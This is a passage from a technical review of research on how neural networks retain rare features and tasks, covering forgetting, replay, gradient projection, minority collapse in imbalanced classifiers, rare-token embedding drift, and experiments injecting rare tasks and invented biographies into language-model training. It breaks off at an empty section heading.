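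The protection is incomplete in practice. Masip and colleagues point out that weight decay shrinks unused features even when the gradient does not change them. When they trained a single-layer version of their model on five regression tasks in sequence, tasks that used separate features did not interfere, but tasks that activated the same features in different ways caused substantial forgetting. Adding probes made the forgetting worse because fewer directions remained that no probe could read. In deeper versions, even the tasks with separate features lost some accuracy, because several layers jointly determine each feature's vector and a change to any of them can alter it.

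### Weak features and overlapping features

*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) examined whether overlap itself makes a rare feature vulnerable when it has to share its direction, using artificial data with known features. A fixed random network turned lists of 50 features into signals, and a trained encoder compressed the signals to as few as five dimensions. The tasks came in sequence, each with its own set of features, and training always included some stored examples from earlier tasks.

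For each feature, the researchers measured the length of its vector (its strength) and how far the other features' vectors extended along its direction (its overlap). They fitted an equation for how fast the strength rose or fell. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. Strong features were fairly stable despite overlap, and features became more stable the longer ago they had first appeared. Overlap generally grew during training but dipped briefly at the start of each new task.

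A rare feature just after its first sighting would be in the most vulnerable group, since its trace is weak and lies in a direction that common features use. The one-neuron example doesn't fully explain the result, because each common step in that example removes the same fraction of any small tilt, so a weaker trace loses less in absolute terms. Wasilewski and colleagues also gave all their features the same sparsity and did not connect loss of strength to loss of accuracy. The coefficients of their fitted equation varied between runs, but the signs of its main terms were stable.

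Masip and colleagues found that overlap was not the main problem in the image model they studied. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, on five successive tasks, each with its own two classes of picture and its own output layer. To follow features from task to task, they used a crosscoder, a second network that describes several versions of a model with one shared dictionary of directions.

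Accuracy on earlier tasks fell, but the features overlapped about as much as before. The features' vectors became shorter, which Masip and colleagues call fading. Accuracy could also have fallen because the old output layers were using the wrong directions, so Masip and colleagues built new ones from the features' current vectors. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. When the classifier instead had to choose among all the classes it had seen, the features overlapped more. Masip and colleagues call the case study preliminary, and its results depend on how well the crosscoder identified the features.

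### How much capacity is left

The capacity a language model has left after training affects how much it forgets when it learns something new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish text and then trained them further on Spanish. A penalty discouraged changes in the models' predictions on the earlier kind of text.

One experiment compared two versions of a model with 6 million parameters, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in total. The first version improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the second could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Earlier studies estimated that such models can store 2–4 bits per parameter, which is at most 3 megabytes here, so the second version had probably filled its capacity.

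Larger models forgot less, even when compared with smaller models that had reached the same loss in their initial training. A strong penalty reduced forgetting in all cases, but small or heavily trained models then failed to reach the target loss on the new text. Marek and colleagues used size and length of training as stand-ins for spare capacity and did not measure stored information directly. Most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

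These results fit the linear account, in which a network with unused directions can add a feature without displacing another. But they concern the loss of frequent material during later training, so they provide little evidence about a rare task that recurs within a single training mixture.

In the same experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss rose in inverse proportion to the rate. Below a certain rate, there was no further reduction in forgetting. The decay formula behaves similarly because it depends on the product ηG, so halving η and doubling the number of steps leaves the decay unchanged. In a mixture with fixed gaps, halving η slows the decay but also halves what the network gains from each rare example.

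### Replay

Replay, which mixes examples of an earlier task into later training, can shorten the gaps between sightings. In the injection experiment, storing rare examples would make it possible to show 20 of them every 64 steps instead of almost 400 every 1,280 steps. A network wide enough for the rare task should then retain more of it at the same total frequency.

Below the critical width, changing the spacing between rare examples isn't enough for the network to retain the rare task, and replay has to raise the task's frequency. In the worked example at width 4, raising its frequency from 10% to 12% gives the rare feature a direction and reduces the rare task's loss from 1 to 0. It also displaces the common task's fourth feature, which triples the common task's loss from 0.0625 to 0.1875.

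Marek and colleagues show how effective replay can be when capacity isn't the limit. They trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, in that order. Accuracy on each earlier task collapsed without replay, but replay prevented any forgetting. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the old tasks, so they didn't need to store any.

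They got similar results when they trained a released language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They didn't have the model's original training data, so they tried text the model had generated and text from another model's training set. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Ordinary next-word training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn another new kind of text.

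Self-generated replay is less promising for a rare task. If a task makes up 0.06% of the training mixture, a model that reproduces the mixture faithfully would generate it less than once per 1,000 samples on average. The model also can't generate good examples of a task it hasn't learned, and a narrow network in the update-and-forget loop retains almost nothing of the rare task. A rare task therefore needs stored or newly collected examples.

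The timing of replay matters too. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues criticize most methods for replaying examples after a fixed number of steps, because the same number of steps can change a model's parameters by very different amounts. The decay formula supports this criticism, since how much a gap erases depends on η and λ as well as G.

### Gradient projection

Changing the common tasks' updates can also protect rare tasks. Gradient projection removes the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's. In the earlier example with two weights, the common task's gradient is (3, −1) and the rare task's is (0, 1). Removing the conflicting part leaves (3, 0). A step of size 0.01 against this gradient lowers the common task's loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.10 and, to first order, leaves the rare task's loss unchanged.

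To protect the rare task between sightings, the training procedure needs that task's gradient while no rare examples are arriving. It can store examples and recompute the gradient, or store an old gradient, which becomes less accurate as the weights change. In the linear model, the gradient is zero before any tilt exists, so there is nothing to protect.

Projection has a more basic limit in the one-neuron example, where the two tasks can change only the angle θ and their gradients always point in opposite directions. Projecting the common gradient therefore removes all of it. The rare task keeps its gains between sightings, but common examples can no longer turn the neuron back, so it gradually turns all the way to the rare feature. If the common task makes up 90% of the examples, the total loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Projecting both gradients would instead freeze the neuron at its current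 angle.

With more neurons, the common task can improve in directions that don't affect the rare one, so projection interferes less with its learning. Huang and colleagues cite such methods as evidence that networks can learn several tasks together without greater width, but their injection experiments used neither projection nor replay. Projection looks most useful in networks that have room for the rare task but lose much of it between sightings. If a network has an idle direction, the common tasks don't affect the rare feature there, so projection has nothing to remove.

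## When do rare classes and rare words collapse onto one direction?

Rare classes can share a direction even when the network has unused directions. This happens in classifiers, which assign each input to one of K classes, such as "cat" or "truck". The last layer of a classifier has one output vector per class. A class's score is the dot product of its output vector with the input's representation, and the softmax function turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If two classes have the same output vector, they get the same probability for every input, so the classifier can't distinguish them.

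### The arrangement for balanced classes

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they stopped making errors on the training examples. When every class had the same number of examples, the classifiers developed a regular pattern that the paper calls neural collapse. All inputs of a class get almost the same representation. Measured from their common average, the K class representations have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each class's output vector points in the same direction as its representation.

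The cosine between any two class directions is −1/(K − 1), which gives the widest angle that can separate every pair of K directions. For three classes the cosine is −1/2, or 120 degrees, the same arrangement as three features in a plane. For ten classes it is −1/9, or about 96 degrees. Negative dot products are useful because an input should get a low score for every class except its own.

The pattern applies to the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the pattern did not appear on test images in a standard experiment, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance.

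### What imbalance does

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies unequal classes with a model that removes everything below the last layer and treats each training example's representation as a free vector, as if the lower layers could compute any function. Limits on the average squared length of the representations and of the output vectors stand in for weight decay. With equal classes, the best solution is the symmetric arrangement.

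Fang and colleagues then solved the model for a group of common classes and a group of rare ones. As the imbalance ratio R (examples per common class divided by examples per rare class) increased, the angles between the rare classes' output vectors shrank until, at a finite R, the vectors became identical. They call this minority collapse. They proved it only in the limit of infinite R, and found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically.

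They found the same effect in real image classifiers. In two ten-class datasets, they kept all the images of three, five or seven classes and cut the number of images in each of the others by a factor of R. With a large enough R, the rare classes' output vectors merged, and in one network type, VGG13, this happened close to the predicted ratio. Some networks needed an extreme imbalance. For example, a ResNet18 with seven common classes reached full collapse at R = 5,000, when each rare class had a single image.

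Adding common examples can also hurt rare classes when the number of rare examples stays fixed. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues gave each rare class five or six images and compared common classes of the same size with common classes 1,000 times as large. The larger common classes lowered test accuracy on the rare ones, in some cases to less than 10%, because the networks misclassified many rare images as common classes.

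### An exact threshold

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact point of collapse. In their version of the model, the loss is an average over all N training examples. Two penalties replace the length limits: λ_W/2 times the squared length of each output vector, and λ_H/2 times the squared length of each example's representation. Rare classes with n examples each merge when

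√(λ_W λ_H) > √n / N.

A short curvature calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the same condition. Suppose two rare classes share one output vector and one representation. Pick an idle direction u of length one. Shift the two output vectors by +εu and −εu, and the two classes' representations by +δu and −δu. For small shifts, the total changes by approximately

λ_W ε² + λ_H n δ² − 2(n/N) εδ.

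The first two terms are the penalty for longer vectors. The last is the gain from scoring each class higher than the other on its own examples. As with the encoder and decoder in the linear model, the slope is zero and neither shift alone lowers the total. Both together lower it only if (n/N)² is greater than λ_W λ_H n, which holds exactly when Hong and Ling's condition for collapse fails (leaving aside the borderline case).

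They also proved that, when there are more dimensions than classes, every point of zero slope that isn't a global minimum has a direction of negative curvature. So this model has no suboptimal local minima like those that trapped the pentagon in the toy model of superposition.

Suppose there are five common classes with 500 images each and five rare classes with 100 each, so N is 3,000. The rare classes should merge once the penalty √(λ_W λ_H) exceeds (√100)/3,000, or about 0.0033. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet18 on such data and saw the collapse at 0.0033. They also fixed the penalty at 0.005 and gradually enlarged the common classes. The theory predicts collapse at 300 images per common class, a ratio of 3, and the experiment matched this. The theory was less accurate about when all ten classes collapse together. It predicts 0.0075, but they had already collapsed by 0.0069.

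Adding common images causes collapse partly because the penalty on representations is a sum over examples while the loss is an average. If we average that penalty too, the condition becomes

π < λ_W λ_H,

where π = n/N is the frequency of one rare class. A rare class then merges with the others when its frequency is too low to pay for the extra length that a separate direction requires.

The threshold therefore depends on regularization, the penalty on large weights and representations. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) showed that with a small enough penalty, minority collapse doesn't occur at any finite imbalance. Its loss was summed over examples, so adding common examples didn't make the rare ones count for less. Fang and colleagues, who averaged the loss, warn that a large enough imbalance can cause collapse under any fixed penalty, however small.

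Many networks apply a ReLU before the last layer, so their representations have no negative entries. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, solved this case for any mixture of class sizes. A class with n examples collapses if

n ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W λ_H.

With the numbers above, the threshold is slightly lower, at 0.0032. The representations of the collapsed classes shrink to zero. According to the paper's formula, the collapsed classes' shared output vector points directly away from a weighted sum of the common classes' representations. Even when rare classes avoid collapse, the angles between their output vectors are smaller than those between the common classes' output vectors.

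The effect occurs in contrastive learning as well as in softmax classifiers. Contrastive learning trains representations by pulling examples of the same class together and pushing other examples away. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes must merge there when their frequency falls below a threshold, but they may already merge at higher frequencies.

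### Collapse is different from displacement

In the linear model, a rare feature loses its direction to a common feature with higher utility, and using an idle direction adds no penalty. The curvature calculation for two merged classes also assumes that an idle direction is available, but here using it would increase the penalty. The rare classes therefore merge with one another, while the common classes keep separate directions.

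The two problems therefore need different solutions, although raising the frequency of rare examples helps with both. A wider network has room for a displaced feature, but the thresholds for minority collapse don't depend on width once there are at least as many dimensions as classes. Weaker regularization can prevent minority collapse but can't add the dimension that a displaced feature needs.

The errors differ too. Just past the threshold, Hong and Ling's model can still identify an input as belonging to some rare class, but it gives all the rare classes the same probability.

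### Why rare words drift together

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. It has far more classes than dimensions, a case that Dang and colleagues leave open, so the exact thresholds don't apply to it. The gradient still explains why the output vectors of rare tokens become similar.

Suppose the model represents the current context as h and gives each token v a probability p. If v is the correct next token, a training step of size η adds η(1 − p)h to v's output vector, moving it towards h. Whenever another token is correct, the step subtracts ηp·h from v's output vector, moving it away from h.

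At the start of training, the pushes on a rare token greatly outweigh the pulls. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token has an initial probability of about 0.00002. Over a million positions, the pushes on a token add up to about 20 units, while a token that is correct only once receives about one unit of pull. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes the same imbalance as a possible cause of minority collapse in image classifiers.

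The push depends on the token only through p, so rare tokens with similar probabilities all move in nearly the same direction, away from the typical context. Suppose two of their output vectors start perpendicular with length 1, and the pushes move both by a distance s in a third perpendicular direction. The cosine between them becomes s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.9 at s = 3. The difference between the vectors stays the same, but it becomes small compared with the part they share as s grows. In minority collapse, by contrast, the vectors become identical.

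In 2019, Gao and colleagues described how word vectors crowd into a narrow cone and called this the representation degeneration problem. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tracked the vectors of frequent and rare tokens separately through early training and proposed that the rare ones degenerate first and then affect the rest. Freezing the rare tokens' vectors during training reduced the problem across the whole vocabulary, which supports this explanation. The paper traces the main cause to the training updates that push rare tokens' vectors when the correct token is a more common one.

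*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to the optimizer. At each position, the pushes and the pull sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average output vector unchanged. Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each token's updates separately, which enlarges the pushes on rare tokens relative to the pulls on common ones and makes the average drift. The two explanations are compatible, since the pushes set the direction and Adam magnifies them.

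A drift shared by the whole vocabulary has no direct effect on predictions, because it adds the same amount to every score and softmax cancels it. A drift shared only by rare tokens lowers all their probabilities together, which is usually correct because rare tokens seldom come next. The model then has to use the remaining differences between the rare tokens' vectors to predict the right one.

### Rare tokens in recent models

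The effect persists at least for tokens that training never uses. Google's open Gemma 3 models deliberately leave 99 of their 262,144 vocabulary tokens unused. These tokens are never correct, so training only pushes their output vectors away from the model's hidden states. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examined the collapse of these vectors in versions with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

When the researchers fine-tuned on a symbolic reasoning task, accuracy reached 90% after about 500 steps with adjectives or letters as symbols, and after about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. They suggest that collapsed vectors may explain the delay. However, the rest of the model was also never trained with these tokens as input, which could slow learning by itself. Rare tokens receive some pulls during training, unlike unused ones, so the slowdown should be smaller for them.

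Other studies have looked for neurons that affect rare tokens in particular. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) intervenes on one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on rare tokens changes. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found that a small group of neurons has an exceptionally strong influence on these predictions. When they ranked neurons by influence, the curve had a plateau, then a power-law decline and finally a rapid drop. This structure was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. The influential neurons tended to be active together but not with other neurons.

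A shared direction could explain why such neurons exist, since a neuron that adds to the representation along that direction would raise or lower all the rare tokens' scores at once. But a change in loss doesn't show which direction a neuron uses, so these results don't establish that the neurons work this way. *Distributed Specialization* also excludes the rarest tokens, which are the most likely to have collapsed, because they behaved inconsistently across its analyses.

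### Showing rare classes more often

Oversampling repeats each rare example several times. Fang and colleagues proved that in their model, repeating every rare example w times affects the best arrangement in the same way as having w times as many rare examples. In the numerical example with 500 and 100 images per class, showing every rare image twice raises each rare class's share from 3.3% to 5.7%.

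They tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with R = 1,000 and six training images in each rare class. The table gives test accuracy in percent, without and with oversampling.

| Network | Common classes | Rare-class accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3 → 41.1 | 40.1 → 58.3 |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3 → 57.2 | 57.6 → 76.2 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0 → 30.5 | 69.1 → 73.4 |
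| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7 → 37.9 | 50.9 → 55.9 |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3 → 53.5 | 64.9 → 74.6 |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5 → 8.1 | 66.1 → 67.1 |

The reported gains are somewhat inflated, because Fang and colleagues tried four repetition rates and reported the one with the best test accuracy. Repeating the rare images 1,000 times, which makes the classes equal in size, was never the best choice. Repetition can separate the output vectors, but it adds no new information about a class that has only six images. Hong and Ling suggest using their threshold to choose a rate just high enough to prevent collapse.

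One can also average the loss within each class and then across classes. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) proves that this restores the symmetric arrangement for any class sizes, as long as no class is empty. But a symmetric arrangement on the training data may not be best for new data. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how test errors arise, that some classes have lower test error if their examples keep some spread instead of shrinking to a point. Whether this applies to a class depends on how many training examples it has.

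### Fixing or centering the output vectors

Another approach is to set the output vectors to the symmetric arrangement before training and never change them. According to Dang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that the representations then converge to the same arrangement whether or not the classes are balanced. The curvature calculation explains this result, because fixing ε at a nonzero value gives the term −2(n/N)εδ a slope at δ = 0, so the two classes' representations start to separate immediately. The best small shift is δ = ε/(Nλ_H), which doesn't depend on the number of rare examples. Hong and Ling cite experiments in which classifiers with fixed output vectors performed about as well as those with learned ones.

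A language model can't use this exact arrangement, since its vocabulary is much larger than its width. Researchers have instead changed how training updates the token vectors. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* weakens the harmful updates to rare tokens and leaves the others unchanged, and tests this on language modelling, word similarity and translation. Coupled Adam rescales the updates in the same way for every token, so that they again add up to zero.

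*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) removes the shared drift by subtracting the average output vector, or discourages it with a penalty, to keep scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. In small-scale experiments, these methods worked better than weight decay and z-loss (a common penalty on the scores), and about as well as capping the scores. Centering can't separate rare tokens from one another, though, because subtracting the same vector from all of them leaves their differences unchanged.

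## Do language models show the same competition?

Language models break most of the linear theory's assumptions. Their tasks share words and grammar, they receive no task number, and their layers are nonlinear. They are also hard to test, because a natural task can appear in too many wordings to easily count how often it occurs in the training text. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing two tasks, mixing them into ordinary text at controlled rates, and training models of five sizes on the result.

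### Two invented tasks

Both tasks use 100 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Each token stands for a different number from 0 to 99, and the model has to infer these numbers from three-token examples. In the comparison task, the third token is "pony" if the first number is smaller than the second and "provisional" if it isn't, so "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". In the modular addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the first two numbers, wrapping around to 0 after 99, so 70 and 45 give 15.

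The 100 tokens form 10,000 ordered pairs. Half were for training and half for testing, so memorizing the training pairs doesn't help with the test. Each injected example and the end-of-document token after it replaced the first four tokens of a training sequence. The rest of the text came from Dolma, a public collection.

The models belong to OLMo, a family of open language models. Their names are only rough guides to their sizes.

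| Model | Parameters | Width | Layers | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 8 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 16 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 | 565 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 164 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 16 | 45 |

(The last column assumes a full run of 210 billion tokens, or about 50,000 steps.)

The injected frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which Huang and colleagues describe as roughly 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. A batch in the comparison runs held 4.2 million tokens, so one example per batch is a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. (The top figure doesn't fit this way of counting. It does fit if one counts all four tokens of each example in sequences of 512 tokens, a length used in one of the experiments.)

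At one example per batch, a full run contains 50,000 examples, or about ten per training pair. At the lowest frequency, it contains 5,000, or about one per pair.

These rates are meant to resemble those of natural tasks. For comparison, Huang and colleagues searched the training text for examples of two similar natural tasks: continuing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number, and completing sums such as "12 + 30 =". They estimated a minimum frequency for each task and also tracked the models' loss on both.

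### Which models learned the rare tasks

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller models. This held for accuracy on the test pairs as well as training loss, so the larger models had learned how the tasks work rather than just memorizing more examples. Within a run, a model learned the injected comparison task and the two natural tasks in order of frequency.

On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was frequent enough. In grokking, a model first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

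This pattern agrees with the utility ranking, but size could help with rare tasks for other reasons. Larger models might need fewer examples to learn the same thing, or they might express functions that smaller models can't. They might also start with more useful random features, because a wide network is more likely to contain neurons that already correlate with what a task needs. Huang and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary to their own, but each one on its own makes a different prediction about a small model that has failed to learn a rare task.

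| Explanation | If the model trains much longer | If the task becomes more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with common tasks | It still fails | It learns the task |
| Larger models need fewer examples | It learns the task eventually | It learns the task sooner |
| Larger models can express more | It still fails | It still fails |
| Larger models start with better features | It probably learns the task, slowly | It learns the task sooner |

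### One curve for all sizes, until the task becomes rare

The most useful result for separating these explanations is in an appendix, where Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text at the same point in training. When the task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so a small model and a large one with the same loss on web text had about the same loss on the task. In this range, size seems only to reduce the amount of data a model needs.

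At one example per batch, the smaller models' task loss curves separated from the shared curve one by one, and each levelled off at a different value.

The number of examples seen can't easily explain why small models do worse on the injected task than large models with the same loss on web text. A small model needs more text to reach that loss, so it has seen more examples of the task by then. Larger models also reached a lower task loss at equal compute when each batch contained one task example, even though they saw fewer examples. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so for the same compute the 20M model can train on about 45 times as many tokens, and task examples, as the 1B model.

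A lack of expressive power also cannot explain why the small models failed on the comparison task, because they did about as well as the larger ones when the task was more frequent. The evidence from modular addition is weaker. Only larger models grokked it, so the small ones may have been unable to represent the solution alongside everything else they had learned.

The small models had probably also used up more of their capacity, because they trained on far more tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues found that a model trained close to saturation can't take in new information without overwriting what it already knows. This is consistent with small models running out of directions, but it doesn't show whether they also forget the task between examples of it.

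### Spacing out the examples

To look for forgetting, Huang and colleagues injected N examples of the comparison task every N batches, for N = 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which kept the total number of examples the same in every run. Longer gaps led to higher task loss, though runs with short gaps ended with almost identical losses. In separate runs with 100 examples every 100 batches, the loss on test pairs fell further in larger models.

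The model's size is the same for every gap, so neither expressive power nor random starting features would make the spacing matter. The total number of examples is also fixed, so the need for fewer examples doesn't explain the effect either. Forgetting could explain it, but as in the synthetic injection experiment, it's also possible that one large batch of examples teaches a model less than many small ones.

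### Finding the order of the tokens

A model that has learned the comparison task should represent the order of the 100 tokens somewhere. Huang and colleagues looked for this representation with distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction whose value can be swapped between inputs with a predictable effect on the answer. They chose this method because the model might not use a direction that only correlates with the order.

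Suppose the model compares 20 with 50 and answers "true". In a second input, the first token stands for 70. The researchers copy only the first token's value along the candidate direction from the second input into the first. If this direction carries the token's number, the model should now answer "false", as it would when comparing 70 with 50.

They fitted the direction on 1,000 such pairs of inputs and searched across the layers. In the first layer's residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), they found a single direction for which 96% of swaps gave the expected answer. If the pairs were random, swaps with no effect would still have given the expected answer about two thirds of the time, so the direction clearly affects the model's answers.

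This search used a model that had learned the task. To compare all the models, Huang and colleagues measured how well a linear regression could recover the order of the tokens from the 50 directions in which the representations vary most. With only 100 tokens, the regression might recover part of the order by chance, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute values. Fifty directions are also most of the 4M model's 64 dimensions but about 1% of the 4B model's, so the measure is uneven across sizes.

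### Counting Fourier modes

Earlier research found that networks which grok modular addition use sines and cosines. For a whole number k, they represent n as the point on a circle at angle 2πkn/100. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which wraps around at 100 automatically. Each k gives a Fourier mode, with one cosine and one sine.

In each layer, Huang and colleagues averaged the residual-stream vectors of all inputs with the same answer, which gave 100 average vectors. Then they calculated how much of the variance among these averages each mode accounted for. An even spread would give each mode 2/99 of the variance, or about 2%. They counted a mode as present in a layer if its share was more than twice that, and added up the counts over all the layers.

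A mode present in ten layers counts ten times in the total, and the 4M model has half as many layers as the others. The total therefore measures how widely the solution has spread through a model more than how many separate features the model has.

For both tasks, the features were clearer in larger models and at higher task frequencies, and their presence closely tracked test accuracy. In the small models, then, the features were weak or missing rather than present but unused, as the linear theory predicts for a rare feature below its critical width. But all the rival explanations predict this too, because a model that hasn't learned a task should lack its features whatever the reason it failed.

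### Do updates from ordinary text interfere?

Huang and colleagues also looked at gradients in the 20M, 300M and 1B models, using the runs with 100 comparison examples every 100 steps. They disabled the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons in a transformer) one at a time and found that the first layer had the strongest effect on the models' output. They then took the neurons with the largest gradients from this layer.

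At each step, they calculated the task direction, the gradient of the task loss over all 10,000 pairs, and compared it with the gradient of the actual batch. They also split the batch gradient into a part from the task tokens and a part from all other text.

At the injection steps, the cosine between the gradient of the whole batch and the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. It usually returned towards zero between injections. In the 20M model, it fluctuated widely, even at the injection steps. The gradient from the other text alone had a cosine of 0.10 ± 0.09 with the task direction in the 20M model, compared with 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model.

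Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model and hardly at all in the large one. But only a negative cosine indicates a conflict, and the 20M value is positive. A value of 0.10 means that a small training step on ordinary text would, on average, slightly reduce the task loss, at least as far as these neurons are concerned. The measurement shows that ordinary text moves the small model's weights along the direction the task depends on, but not that it erases the task.

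Geometry explains part of the difference in spread. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n. A first-layer neuron has 192 input weights in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model, so with equal numbers of neurons, chance alone would make the spread about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. The measured spread was about 4.5 times smaller. Width may therefore reduce accidental collisions by giving the gradients more dimensions, whether or not the model has finished learning the common tasks.

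The mechanism in the linear theory is different, because the common tasks' gradient gets shorter as their residual shrinks. A cosine does not measure length, so testing that mechanism in language models would also require comparing the sizes of the gradients.

The neurons also come from one layer, and interference could differ in other layers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study models above 4B parameters or extreme task frequencies. They also say they varied only frequency because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

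The choice of task may also make forgetting look worse than usual. The 100 tokens keep appearing in ordinary text, where their invented order is irrelevant. If a model stores a token's number as part of its representation of the token, that feature is active in common examples that do nothing to preserve it. In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, such features were at risk of being forgotten. A model might retain a rare skill with its own vocabulary for longer between examples of it.

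### Memorizing invented biographies

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from a separate research group, studied how models memorize facts. The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with web text and trained Pythia models, another open family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A fact counted as memorized if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

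Small models memorized almost none of the 320,000 biographies when the biographies made up a fixed share of the training text. Accuracy rose quickly to more than 60% above a certain model size. This threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the text.

Frequency also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Each biography is still rare at these shares because they are divided among a great many people. By the paper's numbers, at a 30% share, a biography in the 70M model's mixture recurs about once every 107 million tokens.

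Gu and colleagues then tested whether more training would help. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70M model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. They also trained the 410M model four times longer, until it had seen each about 200 times. Accuracy stayed near zero in both, which suggests that more repetition alone doesn't enable small models to learn the biographies at this share.

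The time needed to learn also grew too fast to be explained by the number of sightings alone. If only sightings mattered, halving the biographies' share r would double the number of steps. For the 70M model, the required steps grew linearly with 1/r while r was above 0.4, but much faster below that. At r = 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the higher shares, and more than twice the steps predicted by an exponential fit.

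The linear model behaves similarly near its threshold, though neither paper makes this comparison. A small trace of a rare feature grows by a factor of about 1 + 2η(πλ − μ) per step, where πλ is the feature's utility and μ is the utility of the weakest occupied direction. The time it needs to grow is therefore proportional to 1/(πλ − μ). This is close to 1/πλ when πλ is far above μ, and it increases without limit as πλ approaches μ.

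Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical text, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clean examples of calculating the slope between two points. As with facts, whether models learned this calculation depended on thresholds in model size and in the share of the training text that taught it.

### A knapsack of facts

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing the model to a knapsack with room for M bits of information. Training fills it with whatever reduces the total loss most per bit. Suppose the best possible loss on web text follows a power law,

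F(M) = C + A·M^(−α).

One more bit spent on web text then reduces that loss by AαM^(−α−1), a value that falls as the model grows. In the total loss, this counts with a weight of 1 − r. One more bit spent on biographies reduces the total loss by rp, where p is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. The best model therefore stores no biographies as long as

rp < (1 − r)·AαM^(−α−1).

This is the entry test in another form. The frequency of a fact corresponds to the rare feature's utility, and the value of the last bit used for web text corresponds to the weakest occupied direction. The biographies all have the same frequency, so they become worth storing at the same point, which makes the transition sharp. Gu and colleagues expect the transition to be less sharp in real collections such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

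The argument also predicts that, for small r, the minimum frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies. For each model, they went from the most common group to the rarest and found the first with accuracy below 80%. The fitted exponent was 1.152. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. Doubling the model's size therefore lowered the minimum frequency by a factor of about 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

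They found roughly the same relationship in three families of released models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using questions about real facts and Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. On logarithmic scales, the minimum popularity generally fell in a straight line as model size increased, but the slope differed between families.

The knapsack argument describes the best use of limited capacity and ignores the order of the examples. The null result from much longer training fits this view well. The biography experiments therefore provide little evidence about the update-and-forget loop, because a model can fail to memorize a fact that isn't worth storing whether its appearances in the training data are close together or far apart.

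### Throwing facts away to learn more of them

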